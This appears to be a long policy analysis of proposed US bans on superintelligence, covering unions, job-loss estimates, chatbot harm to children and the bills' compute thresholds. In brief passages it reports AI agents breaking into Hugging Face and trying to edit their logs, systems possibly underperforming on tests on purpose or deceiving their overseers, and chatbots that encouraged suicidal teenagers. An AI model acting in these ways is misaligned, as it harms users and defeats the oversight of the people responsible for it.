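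The unions and the Future of Life Institute have supported each other's texts. In 2026 the Tech Institute helped lead a letter from 40 organisations asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute signed after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). This looks like an exchange of support between groups with different priorities, so it is weak evidence that the federation wants superintelligence banned.

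### Teachers, actors, drivers and electricians

Unions disagree about AI largely because it affects their members differently.

The American Federation of Teachers signed the Declaration but does not oppose AI in general. Its president, Randi Weingarten, wants "the human being" to be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* points out that her union has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI. Wanting teachers to have good tools is consistent with opposing a machine that would replace them. But the money gives the union something to lose if its relations with the companies worsen.

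SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has fought mainly over digital replicas. Its members struck for almost four months in 2023 and won a contract that requires film and television producers to get an actor's consent and pay the actor before using a computer-generated copy of them. The software that makes such a copy can't do anything else an actor does. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, was on the Assembly's platform with Shuler and Weingarten.

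The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers among others, want to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Peter Finn, a vice-president of the union, as saying the technology is "designed to get rid of the driver". The companies say much the same to investors. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has advertised savings of 24% to 40% on driver costs. Its chief executive replies to the Teamsters that trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health. If self-driving trucks turn out to be much safer, the union will need an argument other than safety for keeping a human on board.

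Construction workers gain from the AI boom, at least for now. The electrical workers' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres, which their members build. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support Sanders's bill for such a moratorium. "One loses, the other might gain," the labour scholar Arthur Wheaton told Bomey of the split between unions. Shuler has to keep both sides in one federation. She told Mueller, for *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that she would not support a moratorium. She was also sceptical of proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies, as Sanders's wealth fund would.

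A ban on superintelligence might be easier for these unions to agree on than a moratorium, because it wouldn't obviously eliminate any of their members' jobs today. But it could reduce orders for new data centres, since companies build some of that capacity to train more powerful models.

### Sanders's hundred million jobs

Sanders often warns about mass unemployment. His best-known figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee. The staff asked ChatGPT to read the federal government's descriptions of jobs across the whole economy and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The resulting estimate was that these technologies could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, about three in five, including those of 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of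 registered nurses. Sanders said the total "may be an underestimate", Common Dreams reported.

This is better treated as an illustration than as a forecast. It rests on a chatbot's guess about what chatbots and robots will be able to do, and the staff acknowledge the method's limitations and write that "no one knows exactly what will happen". The share of tasks that machines could do may also differ from the share of jobs lost. If machines could take over 40% of what nurses do, a hospital with ten nurses might dismiss four, or it might keep all ten and give patients more attention. Shuler uses a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers over ten years. Sanders's figure is eight or nine times as large.

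The 100 million figure would not be a prediction about superintelligence even if it were accurate. Shop assistants, warehouse labourers and shelf stockers are among those with the biggest job losses in the staff's table, and replacing them does not require a machine that outperforms every scientist. The staff's remedies include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, letting workers elect 45% of large companies' directors, and doubling union membership, but they do not include a ban.

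Sanders did later propose one, but mostly for other reasons. In the release announcing the Ban Act, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he and Casar wrote about catastrophe and loss of control and did not mention jobs. On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI could eliminate "many millions of jobs", but that his greatest concern was the future of the human race (Yeni Şafak, *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*). Casar gives jobs more prominence. In a post included in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), he says he won't gamble "your job, your freedom, or your life" on the technology.

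### What has happened to employment so far

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to look for early effects of AI. They called their first paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) because young workers might give early warning of trouble for everyone else. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Unemployment among graduates has not spiked.

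These findings are compatible. A company can stop hiring junior programmers without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who wanted to write software but now serves coffee counts as employed. A graduate who goes back to university and stops looking for work isn't included in the unemployment figures. So a steady unemployment rate doesn't show that young people are getting the jobs they trained for.

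The Stanford gap doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, either. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt some of the same occupations. The economists compared workers within the same company to reduce this problem, but other explanations remain possible. Some executives may also be cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work, whether or not it can yet. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make the Department of Labor publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI, which would help separate these causes.

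Better data on today's systems would still show little about how superintelligence would affect jobs. Past evidence comes from machines that took over only some tasks, while Tegmark's argument is about a machine that would leave no tasks for people.

### If the ban works and the jobs go anyway

Self-driving trucks, digital replicas and automated customer service could put millions of people out of work without any company coming close to superintelligence. In October 2025 Tegmark told The World (*Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025) that AI was still well below human level at some tasks, and that guesses about when it would catch up ranged from two to ten years. The Statement would allow every system that companies introduce in those years.

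Less capable systems may even be worse for workers in some respects. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who was due to speak at the Assembly, and Pascual Restrepo described "so-so technologies" in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). These are machines, such as automated telephone menus, that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. They eliminate jobs but don't make the economy much richer, so they create little demand for labour elsewhere.

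The same paper also suggests the best defence of a ban. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation has not caused permanent mass unemployment because new technology also creates new tasks, which people have done better than machines. Superintelligence would be better than people at the new tasks too. Sanders's staff make this point when they write that a factory worker can't learn to code if AI "also takes the coding job". A ban would not save a particular driver's job, but it might leave the driver another job to move to. It would help less if companies built a system just short of superintelligence that could do nine tenths of the new work.

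Supporters can also argue that a halt would give legislators time to protect workers. Futurism reported that at a press conference in April 2026, Sanders, Shuler, Weingarten and Shawn Fain of the car workers' union called for a pause in AI development until there were safety nets for displaced workers. American labour law has usually lagged behind economic change. Congress didn't guarantee most private-sector workers the right to organise until 1935, or set a national minimum wage until 1938, generations after the first factories opened. If AI changes the economy in ten years, as Sanders's staff think it could, legislators will have much less time to catch up.

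A ban on superintelligence alone would give workers little of this time, because employers could keep installing the models they already have. Developers who could no longer compete to build the most powerful system might put more money into selling cheaper office automation, and some workers could then lose their jobs sooner. A pause on all advanced models, which the Ban Act also contains, would help more. But it would end once a federal agency had rules for safe and secure development, and the release lists no condition about wages, unions or unemployment. If the unions want the pause to last until displaced workers have a safety net, they will have to get that condition into the bill. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

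## The argument from harm to children

Parents' groups in the coalition start from harm that they say AI has already done. Many of their complaints concern companion chatbots, programs that play a friend, a lover or a fictional character and keep up the relationship for weeks or months. Others concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. None of these products is close to superintelligence, so the harm alone isn't a reason to ban superintelligence. To connect the harm to a ban, some members of the coalition argue that companies that failed children with weak systems can't be trusted with strong ones. Others argue that children need relationships with people, which capable machines would crowd out.

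### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. In sworn testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025), she said that a chatbot had engaged him in sexual role play and claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also said that it never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the app had no way to alert an adult.

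Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Legal Newsline, *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*). She did not rule on whether Garcia's allegations were true, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff would have a case if they were. Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Families in New York, Colorado and Texas settled four more cases (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google was a defendant because it had agreed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and hired its founders (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*).

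Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their son died by suicide at 16. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents allege that it later encouraged him to kill himself. One of their claims is strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

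OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Thubron reports both positions in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

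In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with a dozen others about ChatGPT (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By August another judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Approving lead lawyers is an early step, and a trial could be far off.

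Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15, alleged that ChatGPT had led him from questions about Stoicism to the idea that death was freedom. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two other plaintiffs sued at the same time, alleging that ChatGPT had made them psychotic.

No court has decided in any of these cases that a chatbot caused a child's death. Causation will be hard to prove for any one child, because suicide rarely has a single cause. But the argument against the companies doesn't depend entirely on proving it. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal boy, the product failed badly even if he would have died anyway, and the chat logs can show what it wrote.

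### Whether the companies can be trusted

When the Declaration came out, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that AI companies had already "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale", then warned about jobs and concentrated power (Hardin). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt connected harm to children with superintelligence more directly when he signed the Statement. He asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids", and said this was part of what the big companies mean by superintelligence. He used the term much more broadly than the Statement does, since he included products that children use now.

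The companies may have been unable or unwilling to protect children. A contributor to Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future emphasises inability, asking how anyone could control an AI more capable than every human if developers can't reliably stop a chatbot from urging a child to kill himself. The parents' lawyers focus more on unwillingness, alleging in the Raine complaint that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing, blamed the pursuit of profit.

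If the lawyers are right, OpenAI could have done more to prevent Adam's death. His death is then stronger evidence that commercial pressure makes companies careless than that nobody can control AI. That carelessness is also a reason to worry about what the companies build next.

But distrust of companies supports strict oversight at least as well as a ban. In The Blaze, Max Tegmark himself draws a comparison to a drug, apparently thalidomide, that caused severe birth defects and led the government to regulate the whole industry. Governments made companies test new drugs more thoroughly but did not end drug development, and doctors now prescribe thalidomide itself for some cancers under tight controls.

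The argument also depends on who builds the system. A government laboratory that had never offered chatbots to children would have no record of harming them that way. Character.AI, the defendant in the best-known case, is not a leading contender to build superintelligence, although its founders now work for Google, which is one.

Companies can also change their products. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors. After the settlement, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented Garcia, credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. The two sides may have negotiated that wording, but it suggests that a company can satisfy at least some of its accusers without leaving the business.

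Both companies made those changes after children had died and their parents had sued. Society often makes products safer this way, after the first families have suffered terribly, but it could not do so with a system whose first serious failure was irreversible. This seems to be the best argument for moving from distrust to a ban, though it depends on the scientists' premise that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible. A parent who doubts that premise has good reason to want inspections, licences and liability, but not necessarily a ban.

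### Whether children need people

The argument from child development would apply even if the company were honest and careful. Children learn to compromise, apologise and cope with rejection by spending time with people who have their own needs. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees gives them little practice at this. Robbie Torney (2025) of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, told senators that companies design AI companions to create dependency and keep people using them. He thought teenagers were especially vulnerable because their friendships and romances are already complicated and stressful.

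On this view, technical progress makes the problem worse, because children have less reason to put up with other children as machines become funnier and more understanding. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a "Right to Grow", under which companies should not deprive children of essential experiences "during critical periods".

Scientists have good evidence that sensitive periods exist early in life. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, researchers took 136 young children from Romanian orphanages and randomly assigned half of them to foster families. The fostered children formed healthier attachments, especially if they had moved before the age of about two. But the children in the orphanages had very little adult attention of any kind, while a teenager who talks to a chatbot after school usually still has a family and classmates. The Romanian findings are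 therefore weak evidence of how much harm the chatbot does.

Direct evidence of harm is thin. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites, but many may be doing homework. If heavy users turned out to be lonelier, their loneliness might be a cause of their chatbot use rather than a result. Some children might even benefit, such as shy or autistic children who practise conversation with a chatbot. But a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had encouraged her autistic son to injure himself and turned him against his family, and that he now lives in a treatment centre.

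Even if the argument is right, a ban on superintelligence would not remove companion apps from children's phones. Legislators could address the problem directly by keeping minors from using AI companions, as the GUARD Act would. A Senate committee passed that bill unanimously (Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide after attachment*). Under such a law, companies could still build whatever they liked for adults.

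A supporter of the ban could reply that an age limit on apps wouldn't protect children from the choices of adults. If a machine taught better than any teacher and comforted a baby better than any tired parent, schools and families would be tempted to use it. If they did, children would lose human company even if they never opened an app. This is a reason to fear very capable AI, but like the dignity argument about replacement, it supports limits on certain uses of AI more than a ban on superintelligence.

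### What child-safety advocates ask for

The Declaration would require developers to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts, worsen mental illness or escalate a crisis. Chatbots would have to identify themselves as artificial and could not claim experiences they lack. Executives could face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that caused catastrophic harm. This last clause addresses both the parents' fears and the scientists', but a legislature could enact either half alone.

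A drug-style trial would be difficult to run. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. If researchers gave a chatbot to 10,000 teenagers of that age for a year and compared them with another 10,000, they would expect about one death in each group. A chatbot that doubled the risk would add one more, which could easily be chance. Suicidal thoughts, which the Declaration sensibly names, are much more common, so a trial could detect a change in them. But developers update their models every few months, so the version tested might be gone before a year-long trial ended. Testers would probably have to rely on simulated conversations, which are faster but less like those of a real teenager in distress.

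The families' requests are similar and also don't extend to superintelligence. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification, and said that companies could add safeguards "without halting progress", as carmakers had added seat belts. Habib's parents want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Like the Statement's request, theirs would make the developer wait for proof of safety, but it covers only one product and one group of users. Habib's father also said that AI would help cure cancer, and asked why it had to talk to children at all.

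Some conservatives would give parents more control instead. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) proposes that companies make regular safety disclosures and offer accounts that let parents monitor their children's use of AI. These accounts would show parents more than ordinary phone settings do. Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls but learned about the chatbot only when she searched her son's phone.

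Any of these rules needs a definition of a chatbot. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act covers software that accepts open-ended input and produces responses its developer did not fully determine in advance. It excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The definition would probably exclude an airline's booking assistant but include ChatGPT and Character.AI. The exclusion could also exempt a bot that discussed only a teenager's emotional problems, even though such a bot could be unsafe.

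Blackburn's draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, however capable the system is. This duty would cover even a weak companion app, but it would not protect most of the people a superintelligence would put at risk, because they would not be its users.

### Which groups signed

Child-safety organisations have backed the demand to stop superintelligence mainly by signing the Declaration. Besides the parents' groups already mentioned, the signers include the Heat Initiative, Smartphone Free Childhood US, the Safe AI for Children Alliance and the suicide-prevention group SAVE. Garcia signed both personally and through her foundation.

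Groups concerned with harm to children have not all taken a public position on superintelligence. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Social Media Victims Law Center are not on the Declaration's list of organisations, although the Law Center represents the Habib family together with Tech Justice Law, which signed the Declaration. Common Sense Media signed a separate appeal about children, Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Mothers Against Media Addiction joined another statement on AI, published by the AI Now Institute. Absence from the Declaration's list doesn't prove that the three groups oppose a ban, and the organisers may never have asked them to sign.

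The Future of Life Institute has sought the support of this part of the coalition. In March 2026 it agreed to help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from companion apps. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Tegmark thinks child safety is the issue most likely to get Congress to require testing before release, and that legislators could later extend the tests to other dangers. That extension is not guaranteed, because the scientists also want rules that apply during training, and by then many parents would have what they asked for.

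## Which systems a ban would cover, and where narrow AI stands

A law against superintelligence would help these parents and meet most of the unions' demands only if it also covered much weaker systems. In two bills, members of the US Congress have tried to define which systems a law should cover. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025, about three weeks before the Statement. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Act a year later. Both bills describe what a superintelligence could do and set a compute threshold that brings less capable models under the law.

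### Four definitions of superintelligence

| Text | Compared with people | Range | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | matches or exceeds | most domains or tasks | must also work autonomously and be potentially able to alter itself to escape control |
| The Statement, October 2025 | significantly outperforms all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | none |
| Ban Act summary, 3 September 2026 | matches or exceeds | a broad range of domains or tasks | or could disempower humanity |
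| Ban Act release, 23 September 2026 | exceeds | most domains | or could destroy or disempower humanity |

Under S. 2938 (full text in AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025), a system must pass all of three tests. It must be able to pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control. A highly capable system that only answered questions would fail the first test, unless somebody could easily modify it to act on its own.

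S. 2938 would make developers of large models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. The department would also advise Congress on what to do if superintelligence seemed likely, with nationalisation as one option. Because the bill does not ban superintelligence, its definition of the term matters little. The Ban Act's definition matters much more, since anyone who built a system that met it could go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

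In their first summary, Sanders and Casar proposed banning any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the House bill's definition in nearly the same terms as the later release.

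The change would matter for a hypothetical system that is better than people in 20 of 100 fields of mental work, equal to them in 60 and worse in the other 20. The first wording would ban this system because it matches or exceeds people in 80 fields, which is a broad range. The second would not, because the system exceeds people in only 20. The Statement would not cover it either.

This is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, and some people in the industry think it has arrived. On the day Sanders and Casar published their first summary, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the first wording might have banned Astra permanently, and the new federal agency would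 have had to supervise its destruction. Under the second wording, a human-level system could be legal once the pause on advanced AI ended and the agency approved the system.

People who fear mass unemployment have reason to prefer the first wording, because an employer could replace an accountant with a machine that is equally good and costs less. Many scientists in the coalition have reason to prefer it too, because a company could run thousands of copies of a human-level AI researcher and use them to build something better. But a permanent ban on products people already use would be much harder to pass. The change may also be less deliberate than it looks, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had already written "surpass human intelligence" in the press release that accompanied the first summary.

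Neither wording specifies which humans a system has to exceed, whereas the Statement compares superintelligence with all humans. Today's chatbots answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry better than the average adult, though not as well as the best specialists in each. If "human cognitive performance" means an average person's, a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot on sale now is already superintelligent. If it means the best expert's, the ban would start to apply much later. Unless Congress specifies which in the text, a judge would have to decide.

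Both versions of the Ban Act also cover a system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if it does nothing else well. A system expert only in hacking might qualify. A British private member's bill uses this criterion alone. ControlAI drafted it, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. This definition closely fits the fear of losing control, and it avoids the question of which humans to compare AI with. It fits the other motives less well, because a system could put millions of people out of work without being able to defeat a government.

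Definitions like these are hard to apply in advance because nobody can test what a system can do until somebody has built it. The Ban Act therefore also prohibits systems that show certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

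The Ban Act's part about deception, read literally, could cover many systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to edit their logs, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. S. 2938 is narrower, since its term "scheming behavior" covers only attempts to deceive a system's designers or operators. The Ban Act's sponsors probably don't mean to outlaw every chatbot, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill wouldn't do so automatically. But that depends on how much deception a system must be capable of before the bill covers it.

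The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order by President Trump, requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It applies only to "non-statutory documents", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so it would not change what a statute prohibits. But if Congress passed the Ban Act while the order was in force, officials would have to enforce a ban on "artificial superintelligence" while using "super intelligence" for all AI, including chatbots.

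### The pause and its threshold

A training compute threshold is easier to apply than a comparison with human ability because developers can estimate a model's compute before they start training. The Standard reports that the House version of the Ban Act generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the figure as "more than" 10^25, which differs only for a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations.

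During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or release one that wasn't already public. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, to suit it to a particular job. Today's models could apparently stay available, but their developers couldn't change them. After the pause, according to Roll Call, a company would have to submit its plans to the new department before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

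OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the Ban Act's threshold but a fifth of the threshold in S. 2938, which covers models above 10^26. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, also falls between the two. Epoch has found that the compute used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth.

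A pause at 10^25 would affect much more than the newest models, since Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above that level by June 2025. The Ban Act would stop work altogether at that threshold, while the EU's AI Act uses it only to impose duties such as testing a model and reporting serious incidents.

The bills also differ in who can change the threshold. The Ban Act would have the secretary of the new department adjust it every year. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution, which the president normally has to sign. Congress is slow, so the threshold in S. 2938 could stay in force for years after it became outdated. An annual adjustment could keep up with the technology, but it would also let a secretary who disliked the pause raise the threshold until the law covered almost nothing, unless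 Congress limited how far the secretary could move it.

The freeze on modifications could stop a company from making its model safer for children. Suppose a company discovers during the pause that its public model encourages suicidal teenagers. The best remedy may be to train the model further, but the bill would forbid that for an advanced system unless the bill contained an exception for safety repairs. The company could perhaps put a separate filter in front of the model, if the department didn't count that as modifying the system. It could also withdraw the model, which many parents would accept but other users might not.

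### Why lawmakers count operations

A compute threshold can quickly become misleading as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the Ban Act's threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The model still outperformed the original GPT-4 on most of the usual tests.

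*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, the requirement falls by about 65% a year. To keep covering models of the same ability, the secretary would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^24 after one year, 1.3 × 10^24 after two and 4.4 × 10^23 after three. By then the threshold would cover many more companies, and probably some university laboratories.

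Some improvements hardly show up in training compute. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer before replying, which uses computing power after training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with much less compute. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

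Lawmakers still use compute thresholds because the alternatives also have problems. Tests of ability come after training, which may be too late if the extinction argument is right. A capable system might also do badly on a test on purpose, but it can't change how much compute was used to train it. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts nearly every small company and university, and an inspector can check a developer's figures against its chips and electricity bills. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

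This seems right, and it suits S. 2938 better than the Ban Act. A filter's errors matter less when it leads to an inspection, because the inspector will notice if a model is harmless, whereas a filter that leads directly to a halt delays every harmless model above the threshold. It also misses dangerous models below the threshold, which is why the Ban Act needs its clauses about precursors. Hawley and Blumenthal evidently expected their threshold to go out of date, since their bill requires the Energy Department to plan for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

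### Five systems

The table applies the Ban Act, as its sponsors and the press describe it, to five systems.

| System | Would the pause stop it? | Would the permanent ban or the precursor rules? | Who has most reason to want it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | No | Only if it could help design a weapon | Almost nobody |
| Companion chatbot for teenagers, based on an existing model | Only if the maker fine-tunes a large model | Probably not | Parents, and people who object to machines as friends |
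| Agent that replaces a call centre | Probably not | No | Unions |
| New general model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Only if it proved capable enough | Scientists, and people who want a public vote first |
| System that automates AI research | If it is large enough | Probably | Scientists |

The pause would not cover the protein model, which is far too small. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the version that won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, about one three-thousandth of the threshold. A ban on systems that outperform humans in most domains would not cover AlphaFold either, because it does so at only one task. The rule about weapons could still affect some related tools. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins so that some of them got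 past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Somebody who fears an AI-assisted pandemic might want limits on such tools, while most other members of the coalition want more of them.

Whether the pause covers the companion chatbot depends on a technical choice that parents wouldn't notice. If a start-up fine-tunes the largest version of Llama 3.1 to play a teenager's boyfriend, it is modifying a model above the threshold, which the pause forbids. The pause doesn't apply if the start-up fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter version, which took about 6.5 × 10^24 operations to train and is good enough for the purpose. The start-up could also leave the weights unchanged and give a public model written instructions for playing the character.

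The precursor rule about deception may not help parents like Megan Garcia, who testified that a chatbot had told her son it was a licensed psychotherapist. That was deceptive, but lawmakers who worry about superintelligence usually have in mind a system that misleads the people who are supposed to control it. Parents would be safer relying on the GUARD Act's age limit.

A company that wants to replace its call centre can connect a public model to its customer records and use it as an agent to handle refunds and complaints. This requires no new training, so the pause wouldn't prevent it. The pause might even make the agent more attractive to buyers, who could be confident that no better one would come out next month. Unions have the strongest objection to this use. A scientist worried about extinction has little reason to object, as long as the agent can't get into systems it was never meant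 to use. Someone who argues from human dignity might object, though probably less than to a machine that looks after children.

The pause is mainly meant to stop new general models. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^25 operations (6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13). This is three times the Ban Act's threshold but less than a third of the threshold in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so that bill would not cover the model. With 2024 methods, the model might be about as capable as the largest Llama 3.1. Later methods would make it much more capable, but nobody would know by how much until it was finished.

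More of the coalition's motives apply to this model than to any of the other four. Scientists may think it brings companies closer to a system they can't control. Sanders wants the public to have a say first, and unions want time to prepare. Bannon mainly wants the government to approve models before release, which the Ban Act would require after the pause. Parents want somebody to test the model before children can use it. All of them could support a delay.

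Systems that automate AI research are the hardest to define. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement. In the Orlando Advocate, he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The pause would stop such a system if its training exceeded the threshold, and the precursor rule could apply even if it didn't.

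The phrase "instead of humans" doesn't make clear whether a ban would cover a system that does all the work of developing AI if an engineer approves the result. Since the 2010s, engineers have used programs that try out thousands of designs for a neural network and keep the best, and programmers at AI companies now use models to write code. A strict reading would interfere with ordinary programming, but a loose one would let a company escape the rule by paying someone to approve the system's work.

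On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a milder rule, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). A waiting period is easier to enforce than a ban on a vaguely defined ability, because an inspector only has to check a date. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the process could end in extinction, since the company could still go ahead after the wait.

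Automated AI research worries scientists more than the rest of the coalition. It threatens few jobs directly, because few people do such research, though a union might fear the systems it produces. It has almost nothing to do with why parents joined.

### Medicine and science

Opponents of a ban often say it would hold back medicine and science. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, set out principles behind this objection in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), three years before the Ban Act. He argued that governments should regulate particular sectors, such as health care, instead of AI as a whole, and should define AI precisely so that the rules don't affect harmless systems. The pause does badly by this standard, because it would stop a developer from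 improving a model that helps chemists just because the model is large.

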